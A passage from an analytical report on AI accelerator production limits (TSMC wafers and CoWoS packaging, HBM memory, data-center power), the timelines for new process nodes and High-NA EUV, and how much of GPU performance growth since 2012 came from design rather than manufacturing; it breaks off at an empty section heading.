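| Processor wafers | 10,000 | 26 accelerators per wafer | 260,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 15,000 | 14 packages per wafer | 210,000 |
| HBM | 1.6 million stacks | 8 stacks per accelerator | 200,000 |
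| Data-center power | 480 megawatts | 2 kilowatts per accelerator | 240,000 |

HBM limits the total to 200,000 accelerators. Doubling the supply of processor wafers would add only unused dies. Ten percent more HBM would be enough for 220,000 accelerators, but packaging would then limit the total to 210,000, a gain of 5%.

A new design can change *P* and the lower-case letters, but not the supply of wafers, packaging, memory or power. Suppose a chip that does twice the work of its predecessor with the same inputs is ready nine months early. The company still builds 1.8 million accelerators in those months, but they do as much work as 3.6 million old ones. If the new chip is only 10% better, the gain equals the work of 180,000 old accelerators. If it is twice as fast but needs 16 HBM stacks, the company can build only half as many and gains nothing.

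### Wafers and packaging at TSMC

TSMC describes its leading-edge capacity mainly in growth rates. On its October 2026 earnings call, it said annual capacity for its N2 family would more than double in 2027, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. Most current accelerators use N3, which is more crowded. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that N3 lines would run above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. SemiAnalysis also expected AI's share of N3 output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027.

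CoWoS figures come from analysts and suppliers and differ widely. A Taiwanese brokerage supplied the estimate in 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that appear to refer to CoWoS. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, describes market talk, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) repeats a Taiwanese news report.

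| Source | 2026, wafers a month | 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 聯合新聞網 | – | 180,000 at year-end | 220,000 |
| Chen | – | At least 200,000 | – |
| Tom's Hardware | Over 106,000 | 227,000 | – |
| AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 at year-end | – | 260,000 |

Supply-chain sources told the trade publication DIGITIMES that NVIDIA and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, while Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3-nanometer capacity (Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2027 and NVIDIA's share to fall (Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). NVIDIA could still get more wafers if total capacity grows enough. For example, if capacity grew from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month while NVIDIA's share fell from 60% to 50%,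 its supply would rise from 78,000 to 100,000.

TSMC says it doesn't favor particular customers when capacity is tight (Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*), but customers who commit early still have an advantage. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC now starts working with customers at least two to three years in advance. A company that can design a chip in nine months may therefore have to discuss capacity with TSMC long before it starts the design.

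Prices are rising, but not enough to bring demand down to the available capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC may charge up to 20% more for CoWoS and 5–10% more for advanced wafers in 2027. Customers who want more than their original allocation could pay up to 25% more. TSMC has not confirmed the CoWoS increase.

### HBM from three suppliers

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and SK Hynix has more than half of the market. All three have sold much of their future output:

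| Company | What it has sold | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Contracts for over half of its planned 2027–2028 capacity | Shortage through 2030 |
| Samsung | All of its 2027 HBM4, with long-term contracts for 60–70% of capacity | Worse shortage in 2027, continuing into 2028 |
| Micron | All of its 2026 HBM, and at least $150 billion of memory under multiyear contracts | – |

The SK Hynix contract figure comes from Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company has sold out through 2029. Both claims could be right if customers have asked for the remaining capacity but have not yet signed long-term contracts for it.

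The price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack may rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027, according to a Korea Economic Daily report cited in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026). The HBM for an accelerator with eight stacks would then cost $10,400 instead of $4,800. The new price is a second-hand projection, so it is less certain than the companies' own statements about sales.

Memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory (DRAM) to HBM, but they get far less memory from each wafer. The Decoder says HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as standard DRAM for the same amount of memory, and that HBM4 could take nearly four times as much. That increase alone would cut HBM output per wafer by up to a quarter. Samsung expects the next versions, HBM4E and HBM5, to need larger dies and more metal layers, which will further limit supply.

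### Power as a limit

Powered data-center space is harder to count because companies seldom disclose how much of it is empty, but a large increase in chip output would need a lot of it. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of smartphone N3 wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. At roughly 2–3 kilowatts each, including networking and cooling, those GPUs would need 1.4–2.1 gigawatts. The data center OpenAI was discussing for Jalapeño would provide 0.3 gigawatts.

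Cloud companies told Wei that they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. They were asking him for more silicon, so they had a reason to play down other problems. TSMC has since sent teams to check construction and power at US data centers and says the results are good. These checks are better evidence than the customers' assurances, but the results may not hold for smaller companies that started looking for power later.

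Power is also harder to move than the other inputs. A surplus in Texas doesn't help a finished building in Virginia that is waiting for a grid connection, although the building's owner could send the chips to Texas.

### Which input has been the bottleneck

| Period | Reported bottleneck | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TSMC's supply to AI customers | An Arete analyst, looking back in January 2026 |
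| October 2025 | Wafers and packaging | TSMC, as summarized by VectorShift |
| January 2026 | TSMC's silicon, not power | Cloud companies, according to Wei |
| March 2026 | N3 wafers, with memory also scarce | SemiAnalysis |
| July 2026 | Packaging | TSMC |
| October 2026 | HBM and leading-edge wafers | Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC |

The Arete analyst didn't say whether wafers or packaging caused the 2024 shortage. Packaging is the more likely cause, because leading accelerators already needed CoWoS that year, and accelerators didn't crowd onto N3 until 2026.

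TSMC's Wei said packaging was so tight "that now it limits my customers' growth" and welcomed competitors that could take some of the work (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). HBM may be the tightest input in 2027. CoWoS packaging capacity could grow by half or more that year, but analysts cited in Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* expect HBM makers to meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027. CNews reports that current supply meets only about half of demand.

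Such demand estimates are probably too high, because buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need. Wei joked in July that every customer told him the truth about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth".

Chip-testing equipment can also become the bottleneck. Wei mentioned a shortage of testers in July. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as NVIDIA's previous generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If both figures are right, a factory with a fixed number of testers could test only about half as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips.

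### Why new capacity takes years

The times below run from the decision to build until volume production or use.

| Expansion | Time | What takes the time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge factory | 2–3 years to build, plus the ramp | Construction, cleanrooms, tools, qualification | TSMC |
| Packaging line in an existing building | 12–18 months | Tool delivery, installation, qualification | Estimate, using a tool lead time of 7–9 months |
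| Memory line in an existing cleanroom | 12–18 months | Tool delivery, process tuning, customer approval | Estimate |
| New memory factory | 3–4 years | Construction, cleanrooms, tools, qualification | Estimate |
| Large grid connection | 2–7 years | Utility studies, permits, power lines, transformers | Estimate |

A chip factory still needs a lot of work after its building is finished. TSMC had completed its second Arizona building by January 2026 but expects volume production there only in the third quarter of 2027. It first has to install the machines, connect them to gas, water and power, adjust hundreds of processes, and make test wafers until the yield is acceptable. Customers then have to check that chips from the new factory behave like those from the old one.

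Chipmaking equipment can cause delays too. ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines, which take roughly 12–18 months to arrive once ordered. It can't expand quickly either, because it depends on specialized suppliers for mirrors and lasers. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. By July, TSMC's forecast of the equipment it needed had grown to 1.9 times its original estimate.

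Companies can sometimes add capacity without waiting for a new building. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools to make 3-nanometer chips, which reduces its 5-nanometer capacity. In October it announced another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than 21 months after the announcement, so site preparation was probably well advanced.

Suppliers also hesitate because an unused factory is expensive. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in the glut of 2023. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about spending $52–56 billion in one year and that a mistake would be a disaster for TSMC. According to The Decoder, TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀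 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

### When a new chip only replaces another

Suppose a newcomer with a cheaply designed accelerator secures 160,000 of the 1.6 million HBM stacks in the example. It builds 20,000 accelerators and the established companies build 20,000 fewer, so the total stays at 200,000. If each new chip does 20% less work than the one it replaces, the computing capacity added worldwide falls by 2%. If it does 30% more, the added capacity rises by 3%.

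Which chip makes better use of supply can depend on which input is scarce. The smartphone wafers that could make 700,000 Rubin GPUs could instead make 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips, according to SemiAnalysis. The TPU is the better use of wafers if it does more than 47% of the work of a Rubin GPU. But if each chip carries eight HBM stacks, the TPUs need 12 million stacks and the GPUs need 5.6 million. When memory is scarce and wafers are not, the TPU has to match Rubin's full performance to be an equally good use of supply.

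A newcomer does add to the total if it uses capacity that others can't use. Intel offers EMIB-T, a packaging method that connects dies through small bridges instead of a full interposer. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* estimates EMIB-T capacity at the equivalent of 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. The 2027 figure is roughly 7–11% of the estimates for TSMC. Cheap design labor would make it easier to adapt an accelerator to a second packaging method or foundry, although the company would still have to build test chips and qualify the result. Wei, who has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving TSMC, said choosing a foundry and ramping up production with it takes about five years.

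### Why scarcity makes good design more valuable

If a new design does 25% more work with the same eight HBM stacks, the 200,000 accelerators in the example do as much work as 250,000 old ones. Matching that output with the old chip would take another 400,000 stacks a month, along with more packaging and power. Memory makers might need years to supply the extra stacks.

A better design is also worth more money when supply is short. Suppose an accelerator costs $15,000 to make and sells for $40,000, and customers pay in proportion to the work it does. When factories have spare capacity, a company can raise its monthly output by 10% by building 20,000 more accelerators for $300 million, so a 10% better design saves it about that much a month. When HBM has sold out, the company can't build those extra accelerators, and the better design instead brings in $800 million of extra revenue a month,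 about 2.7 times as much.

A design improvement helps only if it saves the input that is scarce. Smaller arithmetic circuits, like those OpenAI's models suggested for Jalapeño, would help a company that is short of wafers, but they wouldn't let it build more accelerators if HBM were the limit. In that case, a chip that compresses a language model's working memory, as Verkor's VerTQ does, would be more useful. If power were the limit, the 25% improvement in performance per watt expected from Jalapeño's second version would let a data center do 25% more work.

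The bottleneck in AI chip production has moved more than once since 2025, so a chip designed to use fewer wafers may reach the market when memory is the scarce part. Cheap design labor would let companies prepare a version of the chip for each possible shortage.

### Will money and higher prices end the shortage?

High prices have already moved some capacity to AI. Expensive memory has reduced demand for phones, and Samsung expects smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026. That frees N3 wafers for accelerators. If AI's share of N3 rises from 60% to 86%, accelerator companies get 43% more wafers without a new factory. Other customers would then have only 14% of the wafers, so moving all of those to AI would add another 16%.

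Chipmakers are also paying for new factories. TSMC spent $29.8 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. Wei said in January that the 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028–2029. TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. SK Hynix had quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*), but one of its new plants, costing $13 billion, won't open until 2030.

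Analysts on TSMC's July call assumed demand for its most advanced chips was 30–50% above supply and that the company could close the gap in three or four years. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". The brokerage cited by 聯合新聞網 expected a gap of only 15–20% in 2027. Memory makers forecast the longest shortages, but such forecasts encourage customers to sign long contracts at high prices.

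How long the shortage lasts depends mostly on demand. Suppose demand is 40% above supply and capacity doubles every two years, as AsiaAI.FYI expects for CoWoS. Supply would catch up in about a year if demand stayed flat and in 2.7 years if demand grew by 25% a year, but it would never catch up if demand also doubled every two years. In January, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by more than 50% a year through 2029. That is faster than doubling every two years, though some of the growth would come from higher prices.

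Capacity is therefore a firm limit through 2027. More spending could plausibly relieve the shortage of wafers and packaging from about 2028, but memory and power may take longer. A collapse in AI spending would end the shortage sooner, and in October investors were worried about both financing and calls to slow AI development.

A company that starts the 44-month project in December 2026 would reach volume production in August 2030, when much of the new capacity should be running. If design took no time, the chip would be ready for volume production in August 2028, when Samsung expects memory to still be in short supply.

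## How long new process nodes take

Most of the factories now under construction will run processes that already exist or are close to production. Bringing a better process into production takes longer. TSMC said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build capacity for it and ramp up production.

### From a new transistor to volume production

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through a thin channel of silicon. In TSMC's N3, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. As engineers make such transistors smaller, more current leaks through when the switch is off. N2 replaces the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets that the gate completely surrounds, which reduces leakage, according to *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* (Jacobs). Engineers call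 this a gate-all-around (GAA) transistor.

Device researchers first build a new transistor in small numbers and measure it. Process engineers then choose dimensions and materials that a factory can reproduce billions of times per chip. To make N2's type of transistor, the factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts them into strips, and later dissolves the silicon-germanium, leaving gaps between the silicon sheets. It then fills the gaps with insulator and gate metal. If the silicon-germanium layers are slightly too thin, the metal may not fill the gaps many steps later. Making hundreds of such steps work together, which is called integration, takes years.

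Engineers check their progress with test chips that contain large blocks of SRAM, the fast memory on a processor die. SRAM repeats one small circuit millions of times, so engineers can easily locate a faulty copy. As they learn which shapes print reliably, they finalize the provisional design rules and release better versions of the design kit. Early customers start with an unfinished kit and correct their layouts when the rules change. In risk production, the foundry makes customers' chips before it has finished qualifying the process.

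The dates before 2025 in this table are approximate. The plan for shared test wafers comes from a forum post on TechPowerUp, and the April 2025 results come from *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* in Tom's Hardware.

| Date | Step toward N2 |
|---|---|
| 2017 | IBM and its partners present a test chip with stacked-sheet transistors |
| 2019 | TSMC starts research on a 2-nanometer node |
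| 2022 | TSMC presents N2 to customers |
| 2024 | Planned risk production |
| January 2025 | Planned start of test wafers that several customers share |
| April 2025 | Transistors close to their target performance, and over 90% yield on SRAM test blocks |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Volume production |
| Third quarter of 2026 | N2 brings in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue |

N2 reached volume production more than six years after TSMC began its research, and about eight years after IBM's 2017 test chip. *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* (Killian, 2025) describes laboratory work by Intel and the research center imec on later transistors, which have channels made of atom-thin materials. In December 2025 they showed how to attach electrical contacts to these transistors with methods suited to a factory. If the transistors also needed eight years from that point, they would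 reach volume production at the end of 2033. They could take longer, because they are probably at an earlier stage than IBM's were in 2017.

### Dates and gains of recent nodes

The figures below are TSMC's own claims. TSMC made those for N7, N5 and N3 when it introduced each node. The N3 gains are for N3E, an improved version that TSMC began making in volume in late 2023. The logic density figure for A14 comes from DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı*.

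| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | Second quarter of 2018 | N10 | +20% | −40% | 1.6 times |
| N5 | Second quarter of 2020 | N7 | +15% | −30% | 1.8 times |
| N3 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | N5 | +18% | −34% | 1.6 times |
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | Up to 1.2 times |
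| A16 | Late 2026 or 2027 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | Up to 1.1 times (whole chip) |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.23 times |

The interval between full nodes has grown from two years to about three. A16 is a variant of N2 that moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front.

Growth in logic density has slowed much more than growth in energy efficiency. Logic density rose by 34% a year from N7 to N5 and by about 13% a year from N5 to N2. It will rise by about 7% a year from N2 to A14 if A14 arrives three years after N2. Over the same three periods, the work a chip does per unit of energy at constant speed rises by about 20%, 14% and 11% a year. An accelerator company short of data-center power therefore loses less from the slowdown than one short of wafers.

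Logic density also overstates how much a whole chip shrinks. TSMC's figure for chip density assumes 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, according to SemiWiki. SRAM density rose by only 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2, but TSMC promises 28% for A14 (Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*). If the analog circuits don't shrink at all, an A14 chip needs this share of the area of the same chip on N2:

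0.5/1.23 + 0.3/1.28 + 0.2 = 0.84

That is a density gain of 19%, which agrees with TSMC's claim of close to 20%.

TSMC fills the longer gaps between new nodes with smaller improvements. A13, due in 2029, is a version of A14 that shrinks everything to 97% of its original length and width, which saves about 6% of the area. Its design rules are compatible with A14's, so customers can move an A14 chip to it with little new work.

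New nodes may also reach high volume faster than before. PurePC's *TSMC osiągnie miesięcznie 140 000 wafli w litografii 2 nm* cites a Taiwanese press report that N2 output would reach 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, a year after production began. N3 took three years to approach 160,000 a month.

### Samsung and Intel

Samsung began producing gate-all-around chips in June 2022, more than three years before TSMC, but low yields kept most large customers away. PurePC reports that Samsung planned to make 21,000 wafers a month on its 2-nanometer process by the end of 2026, or 15% of TSMC's planned output.

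Intel planned to introduce gate-all-around transistors and backside power wiring together in its 20A node. It cancelled 20A and then introduced both in 18A, which entered production shortly before TSMC's N2. TSMC is introducing the two changes separately, in N2 and then A16, so its engineers have fewer new causes to consider when a wafer fails. According to PurePC, 18A attracted little interest from outside customers. In January 2026, Liang's *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* reported that yield problems at both companies left TSMC as the only outside supplier of such chips.

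The start of volume production is therefore a poor guide to when a chip designer can use a node. A designer needs good yield on a large die, a stable design kit and enough wafers. Samsung started production early but offered none of these for a large accelerator.

### Why experiments are slow

Suppose engineers change how the factory grows the first silicon layers of a transistor. They can measure the thickness within hours, but they can't measure the transistor's speed or leakage until the wafer has a gate, contacts and some wiring. If the result is bad, they have to start again with new wafers. Each round of changing, building and measuring is a learning cycle. The number of successive cycles in a year is

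*n* = 365 / (*L* × *d* + *a*)

where *L* is the number of mask layers the wafer still has to go through, *d* is the days per layer, and *a* is the days engineers need to test the wafer, understand the result and choose the next change.

The next table uses the 80 layers and 1.5 days per layer from the earlier wafer example, and an assumed half a day per layer for a development lot with priority. In the last row, engineers change a step near layer 10 and stop at layer 40, the first point at which they can measure a transistor.

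| Test wafer | Days in the factory | Cycles a year with 15 days of analysis | Cycles a year with 1 day of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 layers, ordinary lot | 120 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| All 80 layers, priority lot | 40 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| 30 layers, priority lot | 15 | 12.2 | 22.8 |

Testing partly processed wafers gives faster results, but the results can be misleading. The heat used to make the upper layers can change the transistors below, and some faults appear only when a complete chip runs, so engineers have to confirm important changes on finished wafers.

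As in yield work, engineers can run experiments in parallel, for example by giving each of the 25 wafers in a standard lot a different setting. This doesn't help when one experiment depends on the result of another, for example when they can't tune the gate metal until they have settled the spacing between the sheets.

### EUV and High-NA EUV

Some improvements have to wait for a new machine. Researchers in Japan first projected an image with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s, and chipmakers began using EUV in volume production in 2018–2019, more than 30 years later. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 3% is left after ten mirrors, and engineers spent years making the source bright enough. The source fires a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin about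 50,000 times a second. Chipmakers also needed new masks and new light-sensitive films.

High-NA EUV is the next version. NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly

*k* × *λ* / NA

where *λ* is the wavelength, 13.5 nanometers, and *k* depends on the process. With *k* = 0.3, an ordinary EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 can print features of about 12 nanometers. A High-NA machine, at 0.55, can print about 7 nanometers, so a factory can make some layers in one exposure that would otherwise need several.

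| Date | Step in the adoption of High-NA EUV |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Intel finishes assembling the first commercial machine |
| December 2025 | Intel accepts the faster second version |
| February 2026 | ASML declares the machines ready for volume production |
| July 2026 | Intel ships the first high-volume logic chips made with them |
| By 2028 | Samsung plans to use them for DRAM |
| 2030 | TSMC plans to start using them |

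High-NA EUV machines cost about $380 million each, according to Cutress (2026) in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel's first use is limited to certain layers in some of its Panther Lake laptop processors, and that Intel has also qualified ordinary EUV machines for those layers. Intel could therefore have shipped Panther Lake without High-NA. Intel had processed more than a million High-NA wafers by September, but that total includes machine testing and research as well as production, according to *Intel Foundry and ASML Collaborate to Accelerate Industry Readiness*.

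The harder test will be a node that depends on High-NA. Killian expects that to be Intel's 14A, which was due to enter production in the first half of 2027.

TSMC is waiting longer to adopt high-NA EUV machines. Its CEO, C.C. Wei, said on the October 2026 earnings call that the technology would be mature and cheap enough for volume production by 2030. According to DonanımHaber, TSMC's Kevin Zhang thinks engineers can still get enough improvement from ordinary EUV, so A14 and its 2029 variants won't need the new machines.

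An ordinary EUV machine can expose 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, at once. A High-NA machine can expose only half that area, so an 800-square-millimeter accelerator die doesn't fit. Its designers would have to split it into smaller dies, or the factory would have to stitch two exposures together very precisely. Masks twice as long would solve the problem. ASML and TSMC aim to have a pilot line for these masks by 2031 and the masks ready for production by 2033, according to Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Jumps Premarket As Intel Takes Early Lead*.

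### What AI could shorten

AI could help with process development, for example by speeding up simulations of transistors and materials so that engineers can reject more bad ideas before they use any wafers. But these simulations have to be tuned with measurements, and few exist for a new material.

It could also choose better experiments. Ten process settings with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, far more than a factory can try. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, researchers at the equipment maker Lam Research had engineers and algorithms compete to tune a simulated etching step at the lowest cost. The engineers did better at the start, when they had little data, and the algorithms did better at the final adjustments. Having an expert start and an algorithm finish cost about half as much as using the expert alone. The test covered only one step, and a node has hundreds of steps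 that affect one another.

The third use is defect analysis. Software can sort images of defects and compare them with each wafer's history, which reduces *a* in the formula. In the earlier table, cutting analysis from 15 days to one gives engineers only 12% more cycles from ordinary full wafers, but 87% more from partial wafers with priority. AI would therefore help most in a factory that is already fast. Rapidus's planned 15-day hot lots would give engineers as many cycles from full wafers as the table shows for partial ones.

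The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers single tasks, such as TSMC's use of NVIDIA software for mask calculations and defect inspection, and doesn't show that any node arrived sooner. When TSMC presented A14 in April 2025, it planned to start volume production in 2028 (TSMC), and it gave the same date in October 2026. Customers' A14 test designs are ahead of schedule, and in July 2026 the test chips' performance was close to 90% of its target and SRAM yields were close to 90%. These results may lower the risk of a delay, but they haven't brought the date forward. AI could have a larger effect on nodes that are still at the research stage.

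Suppose developing a node requires 20 successive rounds of full wafers run with priority. At 55 days each, they take three years. If AI cut the analysis in each round to one day and better experiments reduced the number of rounds to 15, the work would take 20 months instead of 36. That would shorten a six-year project to 56 months, making it 1.3 times as fast. The company would get the full benefit only if the factory were ready earlier too. According to SemiWiki, Wei said in April 2026 that a new factory needs another one to two years to ramp up after construction.

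AI would have more trouble shortening the development of a machine like the High-NA scanner. Engineers could simulate its mirrors and light source faster, but they would still have to build each version, run it for months and see which parts wear out.

### When a finished design has to wait for a node

A chip designer can't reuse a finished N2 layout on A14, because the cells, wires and design rules are different. Agents could make the conversion much cheaper. They could also redo the layout whenever the foundry changes an early version of the design kit, so a company could start sooner without paying as much for rework. Cadence and Synopsys have already certified their layout and signoff tools for A14, using an Arm processor core as the test design (Hardwareluxx).

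But a company that finished an A14 accelerator at the end of 2026 would have to wait until risk production in 2027 for its first chips and until 2028 for volume production. Suppose the wait for volume production is 18 months longer than on N2P, an improved version of N2. A14 uses 23% less power than N2P at the same speed, so a data center with limited power could do 1.3 times as much work. If hardware performance doubles every 24 months, that gain equals nine months of progress, which doesn't justify waiting an extra 18 months. The company should release the chip on N2P and prepare an A14 version for later.

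A16 makes waiting for A14 even less attractive, because it already uses 15–20% less power than N2P and moving on to A14 would save only another 4–9%. TSMC expects A16 to be ready for production in late 2026, but its volume will depend on customers' product schedules, according to 聯合新聞網. That may be why TSMC's April 2026 roadmap dates the node to 2027. The process may be ready before the chips that will use it, so faster chip design could bring its use forward.

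Accelerators have usually reached new nodes late. TSMC's N3 entered volume production at the end of 2022, and NVIDIA's Rubin, which uses it, began production shipments almost four years later. TSMC normally starts a node with small phone chips, partly because large dies yield poorly while defect density is still high, but it planned to start N2 with both phone and AI chips.

Cheap design labor could shorten that lag. In the 44-month example, removing all design time saves 24 months, so a company that now adopts a node four years after its introduction might do so after two. Once the company was using each node as soon as large dies yielded well, faster design would not get it the next node any sooner. At the present pace, a new full node would arrive about every three years.

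## How much of hardware improvement comes from design

Faster chip design can't bring the next process node forward, so its long-run value depends on how much designers can improve chips on the nodes they have. NVIDIA's record suggests they can improve them a lot. Its H100 of 2022 can do about a thousand times as many operations per second as its K20X of 2012, and the company's chief scientist attributes a factor of only 2.5 to better manufacturing processes. A study of other kinds of chips found nearly the opposite, but it didn't measure the same thing.

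### What counts as better

The next table compares the K20X with the H100. The peak speeds and the H100's power and bandwidth come from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), slides from a conference talk. The other specifications are NVIDIA's, and the per-dollar row assumes rough prices of $4,000 for the K20X and $28,000 for the H100.

| Measure | K20X | H100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second, fastest format | 3.94 trillion | 4,000 trillion | 1,000 times |
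| The same, per watt | 17 billion | 5.7 trillion | 340 times |
| The same, per dollar | 1 billion | 140 billion | 145 times |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations per second | 3.94 trillion | 67 trillion | 17 times |
| Bytes read from memory per second | 0.25 trillion | 3.4 trillion | 14 times |

The thousandfold gain is for 8-bit arithmetic on the new chip compared with 32-bit arithmetic on the old one, and it applies only when half the numbers in one of the matrices are zeros, which the H100 can skip. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on both chips, the gain is only 17-fold. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the 32-bit speed of machine-learning GPUs doubled about every 2.3 years, or about 20-fold growth per decade, so these two chips are fairly typical.

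Memory bandwidth, the main limit on decode, improved least. The H100 can read about 54 times as many weights per second as the K20X, which is far less than a thousandfold improvement. Even that gain is partly due to the H100 using 8-bit weights, which take a quarter of the space of the K20X's 32-bit weights.

Buyers care most about useful output, such as how quickly a chip can train a model. On one set of training benchmarks, the H100 was up to 6.7 times faster than its predecessor, the A100, had been in NVIDIA's first results two and a half years earlier. Better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster over that period. Model builders also find ways to get the same accuracy from fewer operations, a gain that no measure of the chip includes.

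### How Dally divides the gain

Dally attributes the thousandfold gain to four causes. Smaller number formats contributed a factor of about 16. A chip multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Complex instructions, each of which starts a whole small matrix multiplication, contributed a factor of 12.5 by reducing the energy spent on fetching and decoding instructions. Better manufacturing processes contributed a factor of 2.5, and sparsity, or skipping multiplications by zero, a factor of 2.

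In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) extends the comparison to Blackwell and finds a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years. He gives a factor for every cause except complex instructions, which must contribute a factor of about 13 if the factors multiply to 5,000.

| Cause | Factor, 2012–2022 | Doublings | Share | Factor, 12 years to Blackwell | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
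| Number formats | 16 | 4.0 | 40% | 32 | 5.0 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | 37% | 13 | 3.7 | 30% |
| Process | 2.5 | 1.3 | 13% | 3 | 1.6 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | 10% | 2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Two dies in one package | – | – | – | 2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **10.0** | **100%** | **5,000** | **12.3** | **100%** |

Each factor's share of the improvement is calculated with logarithms because the factors multiply. The share of a factor *x* in a total gain *G* is log *x* / log *G*. Number formats account for 40%, because their factor of 16 is four doublings and the total factor of 1,000 is about ten. Shares based on how much of the gain would be lost without each factor would add up to almost 300%. Without the process gain, the H100 would be 400 times faster than the K20X instead of 1,000, which would give process a share of 60%. The same method would give 94% for number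 formats, 92% for complex instructions and 50% for sparsity.

Dally's energy figures, which he gives for an old 45-nanometer process, support his two largest factors. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition together take only 1.5. An instruction that does just these two operations therefore uses about 16 picojoules per operation. The matrix instruction that NVIDIA introduced in 2017 uses 140 picojoules for 128 operations, or 1.1 each, which is about 14 times less and close to his factor of 12.5. For number formats, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2, which is 18 times less.

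The H100 draws three times as much power as the K20X. If all four factors were energy savings, it would do a thousand times the work on the same power, so either some factors are too high or the extra power is a fifth cause that the four leave out.

The process factor also depends on what we credit to manufacturing. Dally estimates it from performance per watt, and he points out that the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold between "28-nanometer" and "4-nanometer" chips, although the names suggest sevenfold. If we instead credit manufacturing with all the extra transistors and the faster clock, its share is much larger. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, compared with 7.1 billion in the K20X, and its clock is about 2.5 times faster. Together these give a factor of 28, which is 48% of the thousandfold gain on a log scale. However, part of that factor comes from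 a larger die, and designers also help to raise clock speeds.

The Next Platform divides the thousandfold gain differently, into 4 times from number formats, 100 times from architecture and 2.5 times from process. It counts the move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers as a fourfold gain because they use a quarter of the bits. This division raises architecture's share to 67% but leaves process at 13%.

### From the H100 to the B200 and Rubin

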